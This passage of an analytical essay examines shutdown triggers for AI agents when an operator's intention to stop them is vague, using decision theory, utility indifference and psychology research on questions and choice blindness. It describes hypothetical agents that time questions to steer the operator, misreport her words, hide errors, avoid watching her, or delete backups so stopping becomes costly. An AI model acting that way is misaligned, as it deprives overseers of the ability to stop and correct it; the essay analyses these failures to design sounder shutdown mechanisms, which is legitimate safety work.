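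Maximality also permits the other two acts, and small changes in the stakes don't narrow the choice. If the penalty for stopping by mistake were 9 points instead of 10, all three acts would still be permissible. The post suggests choosing among the remaining acts on other grounds, such as moral constraints. A designer could apply this to shutdown by using maximality to rule out the clearly bad acts, then instructing the agent to pause if pausing is still permissible. Whether the agent paused would then depend mostly on that instruction.

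### Deciding more than once

An agent faces the question more than once. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return $50, half his money. That would pay for a mediocre party, worth +5.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the deal | +5 | −95 |
| Keep the deal | +100 | −100 |

Each act is again best on one sharpening. If Alpha chooses at random with even odds each time, he has a one-in-four chance of investing and then cancelling. That would leave him with +5 or −95, while rejecting the first offer would have given him +10 or −90, so he ends up 5 points worse off whether or not he is Omega. The hospital agent could make the same kind of mistake by beginning to shut down and then restarting the copying a second later.

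Williams's remedy is for Alpha to keep a scoreboard of sharpenings, which are ways of settling the indeterminate facts. Whenever Alpha acts, he crosses off every sharpening on which the act was wrong and from then on considers only the rest. His first choice is arbitrary, but the later ones follow from it. Once he invests, he crosses off the sharpenings on which he isn't Omega, so he will keep the deal.

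When a case changes gradually, the scoreboard can make past choices strongly affect the next one. Williams imagines 99 patches of colour running from red to orange, all of them borderline, with 100 possible places to draw the line. Someone who goes through them in order has a 99 in 100 chance of calling the first patch red. If they have called 90 patches red, they still have a 9 in 10 chance of calling the 91st red, although it looks distinctly orange. Suppose Mara's state changes in 99 such steps, from almost clearly not intending to stop the agent to almost clearly intending it. An agent that has carried on through 90 of them will probably carry on through the next. It has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting that far, but if it does, its past choices are keeping it running when, on most sharpenings, it should already have stopped.

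Adam Elga raised a different problem for Williams's rules. Suppose Alpha can take a few extra dollars, worth 1 point, and make the same decision in five minutes. He loses nothing by waiting. But if he knows that he will then choose at random with even odds, waiting is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if he is Omega

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he is not

Investing now is worth 100 in the first case, and rejecting now is worth −90 in the second. Waiting isn't the best option in either case, so the rules forbid it, which seems plainly wrong.

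One reply Williams considers is that Alpha could plan in advance what to do after the delay, but no real person can plan for every possible sequence of offers. Alpha could instead judge each step by whether it belongs to some good overall plan, without drawing up the plan first. Williams thinks this second approach works, though it departs from the ordinary way of explaining people's choices by what they currently believe and want.

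Williams is most attracted to a reply he calls "mind-making". Alpha assumes that he will act rationally after the delay. On the sharpening where he is Omega, the rational act is to invest, so he is certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the other sharpening, he is certain that he will reject, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on both sharpenings. When the time comes, Alpha makes up his mind about whether he is Omega, and this judgement binds him afterwards even though it has no basis.

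In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams explains why such a judgement might be acceptable. Anyone who says that Alpha chose wrongly has to take a side on the indeterminate question, and their side is as groundless as his. A neutral critic therefore can't object to the act, but could still object that he reached it by an unreliable method, since he could as easily have done the opposite. This is why Williams thinks a good agent avoids arbitrary judgements when it can. Someone who has promised to bring something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon. Similarly, if an agent's instructions clearly permit it to pause, it has a good reason to pause before it makes up its mind about Mara.

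Mind-making raises a further difficulty for shutdown because, on Williams's account, an agent that makes such a judgement also resolves to judge similar cases the same way in future. If the agent decides at 14:10 that a reach like Mara's is not an intention to stop it, it will treat later reaches the same way. It would still stop at 14:15, when she intends it to stop on every sharpening. But in borderline cases it would be using a definition of her intention that it had picked at random and that she had never seen. If somebody has to pick a definition, it should be the designer or Mara, who can at least choose for a reason and tell the staff.

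Choosing at random also differs from tossing a coin in the model. If Alpha lets a coin decide, for the same extra dollars, the toss is worth 56 or −94. No later choice can improve these figures, so the rules forbid the toss. Williams's reason for the distinction is that somebody who chooses at random makes up their mind, whereas somebody who tosses a coin is trying to stay neutral. It is hard to say which of these a program does when it calls a random-number generator.

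In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory and defends rules that look only at the agent's state at the time of acting. Moss argues that people torn between two interpretations of a situation resemble people torn between values they can't measure against each other. For example, someone torn between a career abroad and an ailing parent might turn down a job to stay at home, then leave a year later anyway. They would have done better to take the job, but each choice may have been reasonable when they made it. On this view, Alpha's loss of 5 points doesn't prove that he acted irrationally at either step. This directly challenges arguments from sequences of choices, which Elga also uses against imprecise probabilities in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

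A rule that considers only the present moment suits a shutdown trigger because what matters is whether Mara intends to stop the agent now, and an arbitrary verdict the agent reached a minute ago is no evidence about that. Such a rule also works for an agent that has restarted and lost its memory. But it combines badly with random choice. If the agent checks every few seconds and chooses afresh each time, with even odds, whether to stop, the chance that it is still running after ten checks is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The longer Mara hesitated, the more likely the agent would be to stop. A fixed rule for borderline cases avoids this problem because it gives the same answer each time, and the agent doesn't need to remember its last answer.

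### Working out a cut-off

The threshold pattern can take account of what each mistake would cost. Suppose a is the loss from stopping when the operator did not intend it, and b is the loss from running on when she did. Let p be the probability that she intends to stop the agent. The expected losses are

(1 − p) × a if the agent stops

p × b if it carries on

Stopping is better when (1 − p) × a is less than p × b. Rearranging gives the rule

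stop if p > a / (a + b)

If both mistakes lose 10 points, the cut-off is 10/20, or 0.5. If running on by mistake loses 90 points and stopping by mistake loses 10, the cut-off is 10/100, or 0.1, so the agent should stop even if it thinks Mara probably doesn't intend it to. If the penalties are swapped, the cut-off is 0.9. The 80 per cent from the discussion of tailcalled's proposal is the same calculation with a = 4 and b = 1. The designer has to supply both numbers, since an indifference design, for example, leaves b unfixed.

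The rule is easiest to justify on Williamson's theory, where p is an ordinary probability. On the degree theory, p is the degree to which it is true that Mara intends to stop the agent. We then have to assume that a wrong is smaller when it is less true that it is a wrong, so that continuing to run against an intention of degree 0.6 counts as a loss of 0.6 × b. This is how the bowerbird counts borderline blue objects, and the assumption seems reasonable, though not obvious. On the sharpening theories, p could be the share of sharpenings on which Mara intends to stop the agent. But it doesn't follow from those theories that the agent should multiply losses by that share, and Williams uses it only to set the chances for Randomize.

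Williams also raises a doubt about the first case. He thinks people should average over uncertainty about what will happen but ignore uncertainty about how good or bad it would be. If the agent's doubt is about which of Mara's states deserve obedience, it looks more like uncertainty about values. The loss from carrying on would then be either 0 or b, and averaging the two would be a mistake. Williams is inclined to treat doubt about borderline cases as doubt about facts, but he knows of no compelling argument on either side. A designer can adopt the cut-off as a policy without settling this question, because a company can decide how cautious its agent should be, just as it decides when a lift should not move.

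Choosing a value for p is a harder practical problem. Borel proposed using probability to represent how speakers vary in applying a vague word. A designer could show a recording of Mara's afternoon to 100 experienced supervisors and ask whether she intended to stop the agent at 14:10. If 60 said yes, the designer could set p at 0.6. Other people could check this number, and the designer could tune the trigger before anyone relied on it. But the survey measures how people use the word "intend", and 60 supervisors can agree even if no fact about Mara makes them right.

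The cut-off also has to account for the option of pausing to ask. If pausing brings a loss of c whatever Mara intends, it is the best choice when c is smaller than the expected losses from both stopping and continuing. With a = b = 10 and c = 2, this holds for every p between 0.2 and 0.8, and within that range the agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of p. Mara may have to make a new decision to answer, but the agent needs an instruction more than an accurate history of her intentions.

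### "When in doubt, stop"

The agent's simplest policy is to stop whenever there is any doubt about whether its operator intends it to. In a note to *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams mentions a principle called moral safety that could support this policy. Under this principle, if it would be wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. One might extend this from risk to indeterminacy. If it is wrong for the agent to keep running when Mara intends it to stop, it would then be wrong to keep running unless she definitely does not intend it to stop.

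The same reasoning can also be used against stopping. It may be wrong to interrupt a hospital's records system when nobody has decided to, in which case stopping would be wrong unless Mara definitely intends it. At 14:10 stopping and running on would both be forbidden, but the agent has to do one or the other. The principle supports stopping only if there is some reason to think running on is the worse mistake.

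There is often such a reason. Suppose an agent is drafting a report and saves its work every minute. If it stops by mistake, somebody loses a little time restarting it. If it keeps running after its operator has seen it going wrong, it might send confidential figures to the wrong people. With a = 1 and b = 50, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, which is close to stopping at any sign of doubt. That rule is also easy to explain and test, and it doesn't rely on the agent's estimate of p, which matters if the agent is poor at judging people or has a stake in the answer.

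The case for stopping in doubt is much weaker where stopping itself does harm. If the hospital agent is halfway through moving a ward's allergy records, stopping could leave doctors with incomplete information, while running for another minute might only add a few entries that somebody has to correct. With a = 90 and b = 10, the agent should stop only if p is above 0.9, but a rule of stopping in doubt would make it stop even when p is 0.05. A designer can sometimes reduce a by building in safe stopping points, for instance by keeping the old database readable until the transfer ends. This would make the rule reasonable for the hospital too, and it is probably a better use of effort than refining a theory of borderline intentions.

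Constant doubt is a different problem. Suppose the agent moves records in 200 batches and checks Mara's intention before each one. She is a cautious supervisor, so at each check there is a 2 per cent chance that something in her manner raises a doubt. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent has to stop at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰

or about 98 per cent. It would hardly ever finish, even if Mara never wanted to stop it. The staff might then learn to restart it without looking, and would miss the occasion when the doubt was justified. A cut-off is less vulnerable to this, because the rare success of past doubts would lower p. If only 1 in 100 doubtful moments turns out to precede a real decision to stop, p is about 0.01, and an agent with a cut-off of 0.1 should carry on.

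### Where doubt begins

A rule for doubtful cases needs a way to recognise them. At 14:00, Mara is merely uneasy and clearly doesn't intend to stop the agent. At 14:10, it is doubtful whether she does. If she glances at the button at 14:08, it may be unclear whether her intention is already in doubt. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to twilight, the border between day and night, which itself has no exact beginning.

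The rule "when in doubt, stop" still requires a line, but moves it from between intention and its absence to between doubt and clear absence. Adding another category, such as "possibly doubtful", would move the line again. With any finite number of categories, the same problem remains at the edge of the last one.

Moving the line can still be worthwhile, because it can reduce the cost of drawing it in the wrong place. If the agent carries on when p is slightly above the cut-off, its expected loss exceeds that of stopping by

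p × b − (1 − p) × a = (a + b) × (p − cut-off)

With a = 10 and b = 90, the cut-off is 0.1, and the expected loss from carrying on at p = 0.11 is only 1 point higher than from stopping. A designer who has no good reason to prefer 0.09, 0.10 or 0.11 therefore risks little by choosing arbitrarily, because the options are nearly equally good. The choice becomes serious if a or b is enormous, because even a small error in p can then cause a large loss.

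The number p may be vague too. Perhaps any figure from 0.2 to 0.7 is a fair estimate of how likely Mara is to intend to stop the agent. If the cut-off is 0.1, stopping is better on every figure in that range, so even maximality requires it. If the cut-off is 0.5, some figures favour stopping and others favour carrying on. So if wrongly stopping and wrongly carrying on differ enough in how bad they are, that difference can determine what the agent should do even when the facts about Mara don't. This works only if the agent treats its doubt as a range of intermediate probabilities. On Williams's theory, when the agent knows everything else about Mara, each sharpening gives a probability of 0 or 1, and the sharpenings will disagree about whether to stop however much worse one mistake is than the other.

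Some philosophers doubt that there are layers of borderline cases, noting that people hardly ever talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders reply that people avoid such phrases because they are confusing, not because they are meaningless. Crispin Wright goes further than the doubters and concludes that no case is definitely borderline. Diana Raffman offers some evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

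If Wright and Raffman are right, an agent could classify Mara's reach as a clear case of not intending to stop it without misusing the word "intend". The agent would have no doubt, so a rule for cases of doubt would not apply. A designer who wants the rule to cover that moment has to specify which signs count as doubtful, such as a hand moving towards the button, rather than rely on the agent to notice that it is unsure.

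## What would a vague trigger give the agent reason to do?

With a cut-off, the agent knows what to do in a doubtful case. But an agent that plans ahead can make doubtful cases more or less likely, or influence how they turn out. Utility indifference should remove any motive to do this if the trigger is always definitely on or definitely off. Soares and colleagues did not apply their formula to a vague trigger, but the calculations below do. Except for the original coin example, these calculations are new, so nobody has checked them against a working system.

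### The gap that indifference leaves open

Suppose the trigger is Mara's intention to stop the hospital agent. With the earlier figures, an orderly stop is worth 10 points under U_S, and the formula's correction term, f, adds 90 points whether or not the agent stops. If continuing to run against her intention is worth 0 under U_S, stopping scores 100 and continuing scores 90, so the gap between them is still 10 points.

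With a button, the size of this gap makes no difference, because the agent sees the press and picks the option with the higher score. Soares and colleagues note that any two values express the same preference as long as stopping has the higher one. At 14:10, however, the agent has to weigh the gap against what it would lose by stopping when Mara didn't intend it to. Suppose a mistaken stop cuts the value of the transfer from 100 to 90. The a/(a + b) rule gives very different cut-offs for three versions of U_S.

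| Value of running on under U_S | Corrected score for stopping | Corrected score for running on | Agent stops if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 99 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 0.50 |
| −80 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

If the agent expects to miss some of Mara's intentions, f changes, but it changes both corrected scores equally, so the cut-offs stay the same.

All three agents would respond to a button press in the same way, but they differ in doubtful cases. One stops when Mara glances at the button, while another carries on until it is almost certain. This happens because a utility function, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The correction term fixes the zero of U_S relative to U_N, but nothing in the formula fixes the unit. Multiplying every value in U_S by 100 makes the agent far readier to stop in doubtful cases but leaves it just as indifferent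 to whether the trigger comes on. How readily the agent should stop is therefore a separate decision, which designers can overlook when the trigger is a button.

### A coin toss and two sharpenings

Soares and colleagues illustrate a fault in their formula with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points under U_N if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. It can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the correction term ensures that it expects the same score if the button is pressed. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

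Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The same reasoning could lead an agent to provoke people into pressing the button whenever it is unlucky, or to change the habits of people who tend to stop it just after it gets good news.

Now suppose that the trigger is Mara's intention and there is no arm. If the coin lands heads, the transfer goes well and she clearly doesn't intend to stop the agent. If it lands tails, the transfer goes badly, and she reaches for the button and draws back, which leaves her intention borderline. There is also a one-in-ten chance, independent of the coin, that she clearly intends to stop the agent because the hospital needs the server for something else. I include this chance because the formula averages U_S over the cases in which she intends to stop the agent, and without it there would be no such cases if borderline ones didn't count.

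An orderly stop is again worth 10 points under U_S.

| Sharpening | Mara intends to stop the agent | Expected U_N if she doesn't | Correction term f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only in the clear cases | 5 | −5 |
| Broad | In the clear cases and whenever the coin lands tails | 10 | 0 |

Under utility indifference, the agent's overall expected score equals the figure in the third column, so it is 5 on one sharpening and 10 on the other. If nothing settles which sharpening is right, the score is also unsettled. An agent that is free to count borderline cases as intended gains 5 points, as much as it would by building the arm. An inspector could find an arm, but here only the agent's classification of Mara's hesitation changes, and the staff might see that as admirable sensitivity to her doubts.

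Treating her intention as a matter of degree doesn't remove the incentive. If the agent counts borderline cases as intended to degree w, its expected score is

10 / (2 − w)

This is 5 when w is 0, about 7.1 when w is 0.6, and 10 when w is 1, so every increase in w benefits the agent.

The choice of sharpening can also change how the agent works before anyone thinks of stopping it. Suppose the agent can move the records by a careful method certain to earn 60 points, or by a fast one equally likely to earn 100 or nothing. If the fast method fails, Mara will be in two minds about stopping the agent. On the narrow sharpening, the fast method is worth 50 points on average, so the agent chooses the careful one. On the broad sharpening, every failure counts as a case in which she intends to stop the agent, so the fast method is worth 100 points and the agent chooses it, putting the hospital's records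 at risk.

Arbital describes a similar problem in a simpler design that always gives U_N a weight of three quarters and U_S one quarter. If an asteroid were 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, this agent would commit itself to pressing its button if and only if the asteroid hit. It would then act as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent.

### Fixing the line in advance

A designer could choose one sharpening before the agent starts work. This would prevent the agent from counting a hesitation after bad news as an intention to stop it while not counting an identical hesitation after good news.

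But a fixed line doesn't break the connection between bad news and the trigger. If the designer chooses the broad line, the agent still prefers the fast method, because the designer has already classified its failures in the way that suits it. If the designer chooses the narrow line, Mara's hesitation no longer counts, but the agent can try to turn it into a clear intention. Suppose that, only when the coin lands tails, it says "This isn't going well. Would you like me to stop?" and she says yes four times out of five. The cases in which she doesn't intend to stop it now include all the heads but only a fifth of the tails, so its expected score is

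10 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 8.3

One polite question, asked only after bad news, brings the agent two thirds of what it would gain from the arm.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, though they leave the details to later work. The agent would calculate how well things would go if an intervention set Mara's intention to "no", rather than how well they go in the cases where she happens not to intend to stop it. Changing her intention doesn't affect the coin, so the answer is 5 on either sharpening. Neither the arm nor the question can raise it, and the careful method scores 60 points to the fast one's 50.

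The designer would still have to choose which states of mind the intervention produces, as tailcalled found. Arbital also reports a suspicion that the agent in a proposal of this kind, by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, might assign little or no probability to the world it is actually in, because it disregards real correlations between the switch and other things. The intervention only removes a motive to influence the trigger, so at 14:10 the agent would still need a way to decide whether the trigger was on.

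### Watching the operator or looking away

If Mara has an intention that the agent can't see, better evidence could reveal it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that she intends to stop the agent. A camera would show signs of this in 80 per cent of the cases where she does and 20 per cent of the cases where she doesn't. Either kind of mistake loses 10 points, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Leaving out the correction term, the agent's expected scores are

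0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 without the camera

0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 8 = 71 with it

Without the camera, the agent always keeps running. With it, the agent stops when it sees the signs, because the chance that the operator intends it to stop has then risen to about 63 per cent. The camera gains the agent one point on average, so the agent has a reason to watch the operator, as tailcalled expected of the agent in *Stop button*.

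The correction term reverses this result. It compensates the agent for every intention it misses, so the agent's expected score depends only on how well its work goes when Mara doesn't intend to stop it. The camera would cause some needless stops in those cases and lower the score from 100 to 98, so an indifferent agent has a reason to leave it off. Even a perfect camera wouldn't raise the score, so the agent would give up nothing to install one, just as the agent in the 2015 paper won't sacrifice anything to keep its helpers stoppable. It would watch Mara only if this might save it from stopping. If it began 60 per cent sure that she intended to stop it, and would otherwise have stopped, the camera would raise its score from 90 to 98. A designer who combines utility indifference with a mental trigger would have to give the agent a separate reason to watch its operator, or have another program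 do the watching.

If no fact settles what Mara intends at 14:10, even a perfect camera can't reveal it. Predicting that she will press the button at 14:15 might help the agent, but it wouldn't settle what she intends at 14:10. To remove the doubt, the agent has to get her to make up her mind. It could ask her, show her the doubtful entry, remind her that the job is nearly finished, or frighten her, as Soares worried an agent might under tailcalled's proposal. The agent may also prefer one decision to the other. In the coin example without the counterfactual repair, it does best if she decides to stop it after bad news and to let it continue after good news.

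### What asking does to people

Asking someone what she intends reveals an existing intention if she had already settled the matter. By 14:16, Mara has told the wards to use the old database, and she would say yes however a colleague asked whether she meant to stop the agent. Asking helps to create the intention if the person starts to consider the matter only when asked, or if another fair wording would have led to a different answer, as with the midnight restart. Mara's hesitation at 14:10 may be similar. If the agent's question leads her to decide, there will be a fact about what she intends, but the agent will have helped to create it.

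*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 comparisons between people who answered questions about their plans and people who did not, to measure how the questions affected later behaviour. In one of the studies it describes, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. The average effect was much smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who answered the questions did more of the behaviour than about 59 per cent of the other group. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced the average to 0.15.

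The wording of the question may matter. Asking people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29. Asking only about their intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from zero with only 15 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of question could be due to chance. Effects were larger when the action was socially desirable or easy, as pressing a button is, and smaller when more time passed before the researchers measured the behaviour. An agent that asked "Do you think you'll stop me?" just before Mara had to act would meet several of the conditions for a larger effect.

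Later evidence is weaker. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared that review with one of their own and concluded that the case for using such questions to improve public health was limited. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results, the average effect was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.04. The average in the other 37 was 0.09. The registered trials deserve more weight, so a single neutral question probably has little effect on most people's health behaviour.

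Mara's case differs from these trials, which usually measured behaviour weeks or months after the question and averaged over everyone, including people who had long since made up their minds. An effect close to zero across thousands of people could hide a larger one among the few who were undecided when they read the question. Watching people silently can influence them too. According to *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, people walk more when they wear pedometers, particularly if they can read the step count. If Mara knows that a camera is being used to detect signs that she wants to stop the agent, she may behave differently near the button.

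### Answers people never gave

As well as asking, an agent can tell Mara what she seems to want, and experiments on "choice blindness" test whether people notice when such an account is false. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues approached people in two Swedish cities shortly before the 2010 election. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line and answered 12 questions that divided the left from the right. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly stuck altered answers over the real ones, so that the total favoured the other side.

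When asked to explain altered answers, participants corrected only 22 per cent of them and often gave coherent arguments for the rest. Ninety-two per cent of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position. When participants marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false result. Among 47 people with unaltered answers, it moved an average of 1.7 millimetres towards the true result. The correlation was 0.35, a medium-sized effect.

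Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, but that figure includes people who were undecided at the start. About 29 per cent moved from supporting one side to being undecided or supporting the other. Those who changed had initially expressed less certainty, which suggests that false feedback has more influence when an intention is less settled.

An attempt to repeat the study in Argentina found no such movement. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used a similar trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential run-off. Participants missed most of the altered answers, but none of those who had a preferred candidate switched. In an online version that 3,106 people finished, 5 per cent of those who received false feedback changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9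 per cent of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Some Buenos Aires participants said that strong feelings kept them from voting for the other side. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a moment.

People may also notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, then sometimes showed them the rejected one instead. Participants objected to 56 per cent of these swaps at the time. The figure rose to 92 per cent when it included swaps they identified afterwards from a sheet of all the pairs. Their pupils widened at swaps whether or not they had mentioned them. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had assumed the swaps were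 part of it.

This weakens the claim that people don't know what they have chosen, but it is no more reassuring for a shutdown system. If the agent told Mara "You said I should finish this ward first" when she hadn't, she might miss the error, or notice it and go along because she assumed the system had a reason. In either case, her silence would be poor evidence that she agreed. A log of her exact words would be safer than the agent's summary.

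Mara's later approval would be weak evidence too. People tend to rate an option more highly after they choose it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined experiments designed to rule out the possibility that the choices only revealed existing preferences, and concluded that choosing changes preferences. If the agent's question leads Mara to stop it, she may later say sincerely that she had wanted this all along.

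### The valet and the billionaire

Some wishes are so unformed that an assistant can't help with them without shaping them. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines an ageing billionaire's valet. The billionaire wants to see the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews, but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could manipulate him by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, but would do better to ask what matters to him and pick a fair sample. Suppose, though, that the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it if gently pressed. It is unclear whether respecting his wishes means choosing photographs based on what he says or coaxing him to say more.

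In a harder version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good. He asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, animal welfare, health or the needs of the billionaire's own community, and each would fit what the billionaire already believes. The valet's choice will largely determine what the billionaire ends up wanting. The billionaire has no earlier preference for the valet to report. Forbidding lies and threats wouldn't help, because an honest and pleasant conversation could lead him to any of these conclusions. Armstrong infers that the assistant must work out what the person's values really are, or at least which outcomes would be acceptable.

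Refusing to help may not be neutral either. In another of Armstrong's examples from 2018, an officer called Petrov sees what looks like a missile attack, doubts it, and asks an AI system for something to read about computer malfunctions. The system can predict that he will raise the alarm if it gives him one text but not if it gives him another. If it says that it can't answer, that will interrupt his train of thought, and he will raise the alarm. Similarly, the hospital agent might predict at 14:10 that Mara will stop it if it asks one question, let it run if it asks another, and press the button five minutes later if it says nothing.

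Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the valet example that the assistant's aim is what matters. Someone could ask the assistant what it wanted to achieve in a conversation. If it was trying to instil a particular belief, it would have to admit this or lie, and follow-up questions would probably expose the lie. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that an honest assistant might overrate certain arguments without knowing it and pass every such test. If people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, the assistant's habits will determine how those values develop. Christiano accepted that such errors could happen, but noted that people who reason alone also make mistakes.

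### Neutral questions at set times

In the Petrov case, the system doesn't have to use its knowledge of what each text would lead to, although that knowledge seems to leave it no innocent option. It could choose the text that is more accurate, clearer and more relevant, as Petrov himself would if he compared them, and leave the result to him. Armstrong doubted that this would be enough, because ignoring outcomes might let a person's values drift at random, or let a hidden bias in the rules push them in one direction.

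A shutdown system can go further and take the choice of when and how to ask away from the agent. The designer could write one question, such as "Continue, pause or stop?", and have a separate program ask Mara before each ward's records, with the three options in random order. The question might still lead her to make up her mind, as an election does with voters. People accept that influence from an election because the date is known in advance and no candidate writes the ballot paper. Here too, the agent couldn't time the question to get an answer that suited it, as it did after tails in the coin example.

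This seems a good answer to the charge of manipulation. Armstrong's worry about drift is also less serious here than for the billionaire's will, since Mara can change her answer at the next ward. But her answers would still tend to follow good or bad news, so even with set questions, an agent with the original indifference formula would favour risky methods and would need the counterfactual repair.

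The agent could also influence her answer by controlling what she sees before the question appears. If it processed the doubtful records last, or reported errors only after she had replied, her answer would be biased even if the question were neutral. The designer would therefore have to specify in advance what appears beside the question, such as every error found since the last check, and have the separate program collect it.

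## Would a button, an explicit order or a fixed rule avoid the problem?

A designer could replace Mara's intention as the trigger with something anyone can check, such as a button press, an explicit order or the end of a time limit. The designer could also use what she would want if she knew everything relevant. These triggers would give different results when applied to her afternoon.

| Trigger | When it stops the agent | If Mara is locked out of the button room |
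|---|---|---|
| Button press | 14:15 | It never comes on |
| Request | 14:15, or 14:05 if her warning counts | It works if she can still reach the agent by voice or message |
| Time limit of 15 minutes, last renewed at 14:00 | 14:15, unless she renews it | It runs out at 14:15 anyway |
| What she would want if informed | Perhaps 14:07, when the agent records a wrong blood group | It comes on anyway |

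### Presses that nobody meant

Whether a button has been pressed is clear enough for almost any purpose. A light touch might only half close the contact, but engineers can choose how much force the button needs, and an operator who meant to press it can press harder. The exact force required therefore matters much less than the cut-off for what counts as a desire or an intention.

A button press doesn't show whether anybody meant it. A cleaner may lean on the button, a visitor may threaten Mara until she presses it, or she may press it and shout "No, wait!" a second later. Under the simplest rule, every press shuts the agent down, and restarting it requires a separate action. People have to work out afterwards what the press meant, but they are usually better placed to do so than the agent because they can take their time, know more about what happened and don't have the agent's stake in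 finishing the task. If the designer makes an exception for accidental presses, the agent has to judge what somebody intended, which is the problem the button was supposed to avoid.

The button also does not settle whose wishes count. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same thing, but acknowledges that this is false. A team like Mara's would still need rules about who may press the button and who may restart the agent.

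### Requests in words

If Mara couldn't reach the button, she could still ask the agent to shut down by phoning from another floor or sending a message from behind a locked door. But words are harder to classify than button presses. "Maybe we should leave it there" might be a request or a thought, and "Stop!" might be meant for a colleague. The designer could require a fixed phrase, which would make a request nearly as precise as a button press, but the agent would then ignore a frightened operator who shouted "Turn it off!"

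Thorstad explains how a request could change an agent's preferences. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. An agent might respond similarly for two reasons. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could have very bad results, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will see a difference between carrying on when nobody has objected and carrying on after somebody has asked it to stop.

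Evidence comes in degrees, so a person's behavior can be useful evidence even when it is unclear whether they made a request. Mara's reach at 14:10 suggests that something may be wrong, whether or not it counts as asking the agent to stop. An agent that cared about the results could recheck the latest entries without classifying her movement. But the agent can respect a request only if there was one. If there is no fact about whether "maybe we should leave it there" was a request, there is also no fact about whether the agent would be disregarding one by carrying on.

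An agent that treats requests only as evidence of what people want may decide it knows better. Carey and Everitt point out that agents designed to learn people's values from their behaviour can ignore instructions if they start from inaccurate assumptions or if the people they serve are not very rational. An agent that was sure the transfer was going well might dismiss Mara's order as a mistake.

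For Thorstad, the duty to obey also applies only in specified circumstances, because stopping isn't always desirable. He is mainly concerned with cases where the agent would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. If the agent itself had to judge whether those circumstances existed, even a perfectly clear order would not settle what it should do.

### Why the operator has to be informed

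Obeying requests is of little use if the operator doesn't know when to make one. Carey and Everitt therefore define "shutdown instructability" by three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it, even in situations where the person would not normally do so.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever stopping would be better than carrying on, judged by what the person can see and how the agent actually behaves.
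- Caution: shutting the agent down has an average value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral result for the person.

The agent has to behave in a way that ensures vigilance, so it can't leave this condition to the operator. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital transfer goes well on 80 per cent of afternoons and is then worth 10 points. On the other afternoons it corrupts records, which is worth −50. Stopping early is worth 0. If Mara can see how the work is going and the agent obeys her, she stops it only on the bad afternoons, and the average value is

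0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the agent hides its errors and she lets it run, the average is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

The agent would have stopped at once if she had ordered it to, but she had no reason to give the order. If she knew that it was hiding its errors, she could stop it every afternoon, but her average benefit would then be 0. With information about the errors, she can stop the agent when she needs to and keep the benefit of the good afternoons.

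Caution guards against a different problem, an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the agent reports every error but deletes the old database as soon as it starts, so that stopping is now worth −60. On a bad afternoon Mara would rather lose 50 points than 60, so she lets the agent run. The average is −2 again, even though the agent is obedient and she is fully informed.

When all three conditions hold, the person can't lose on average. The agent carries on only when doing so is at least as good as stopping, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping. Under the caution condition, always stopping is worth at least zero.

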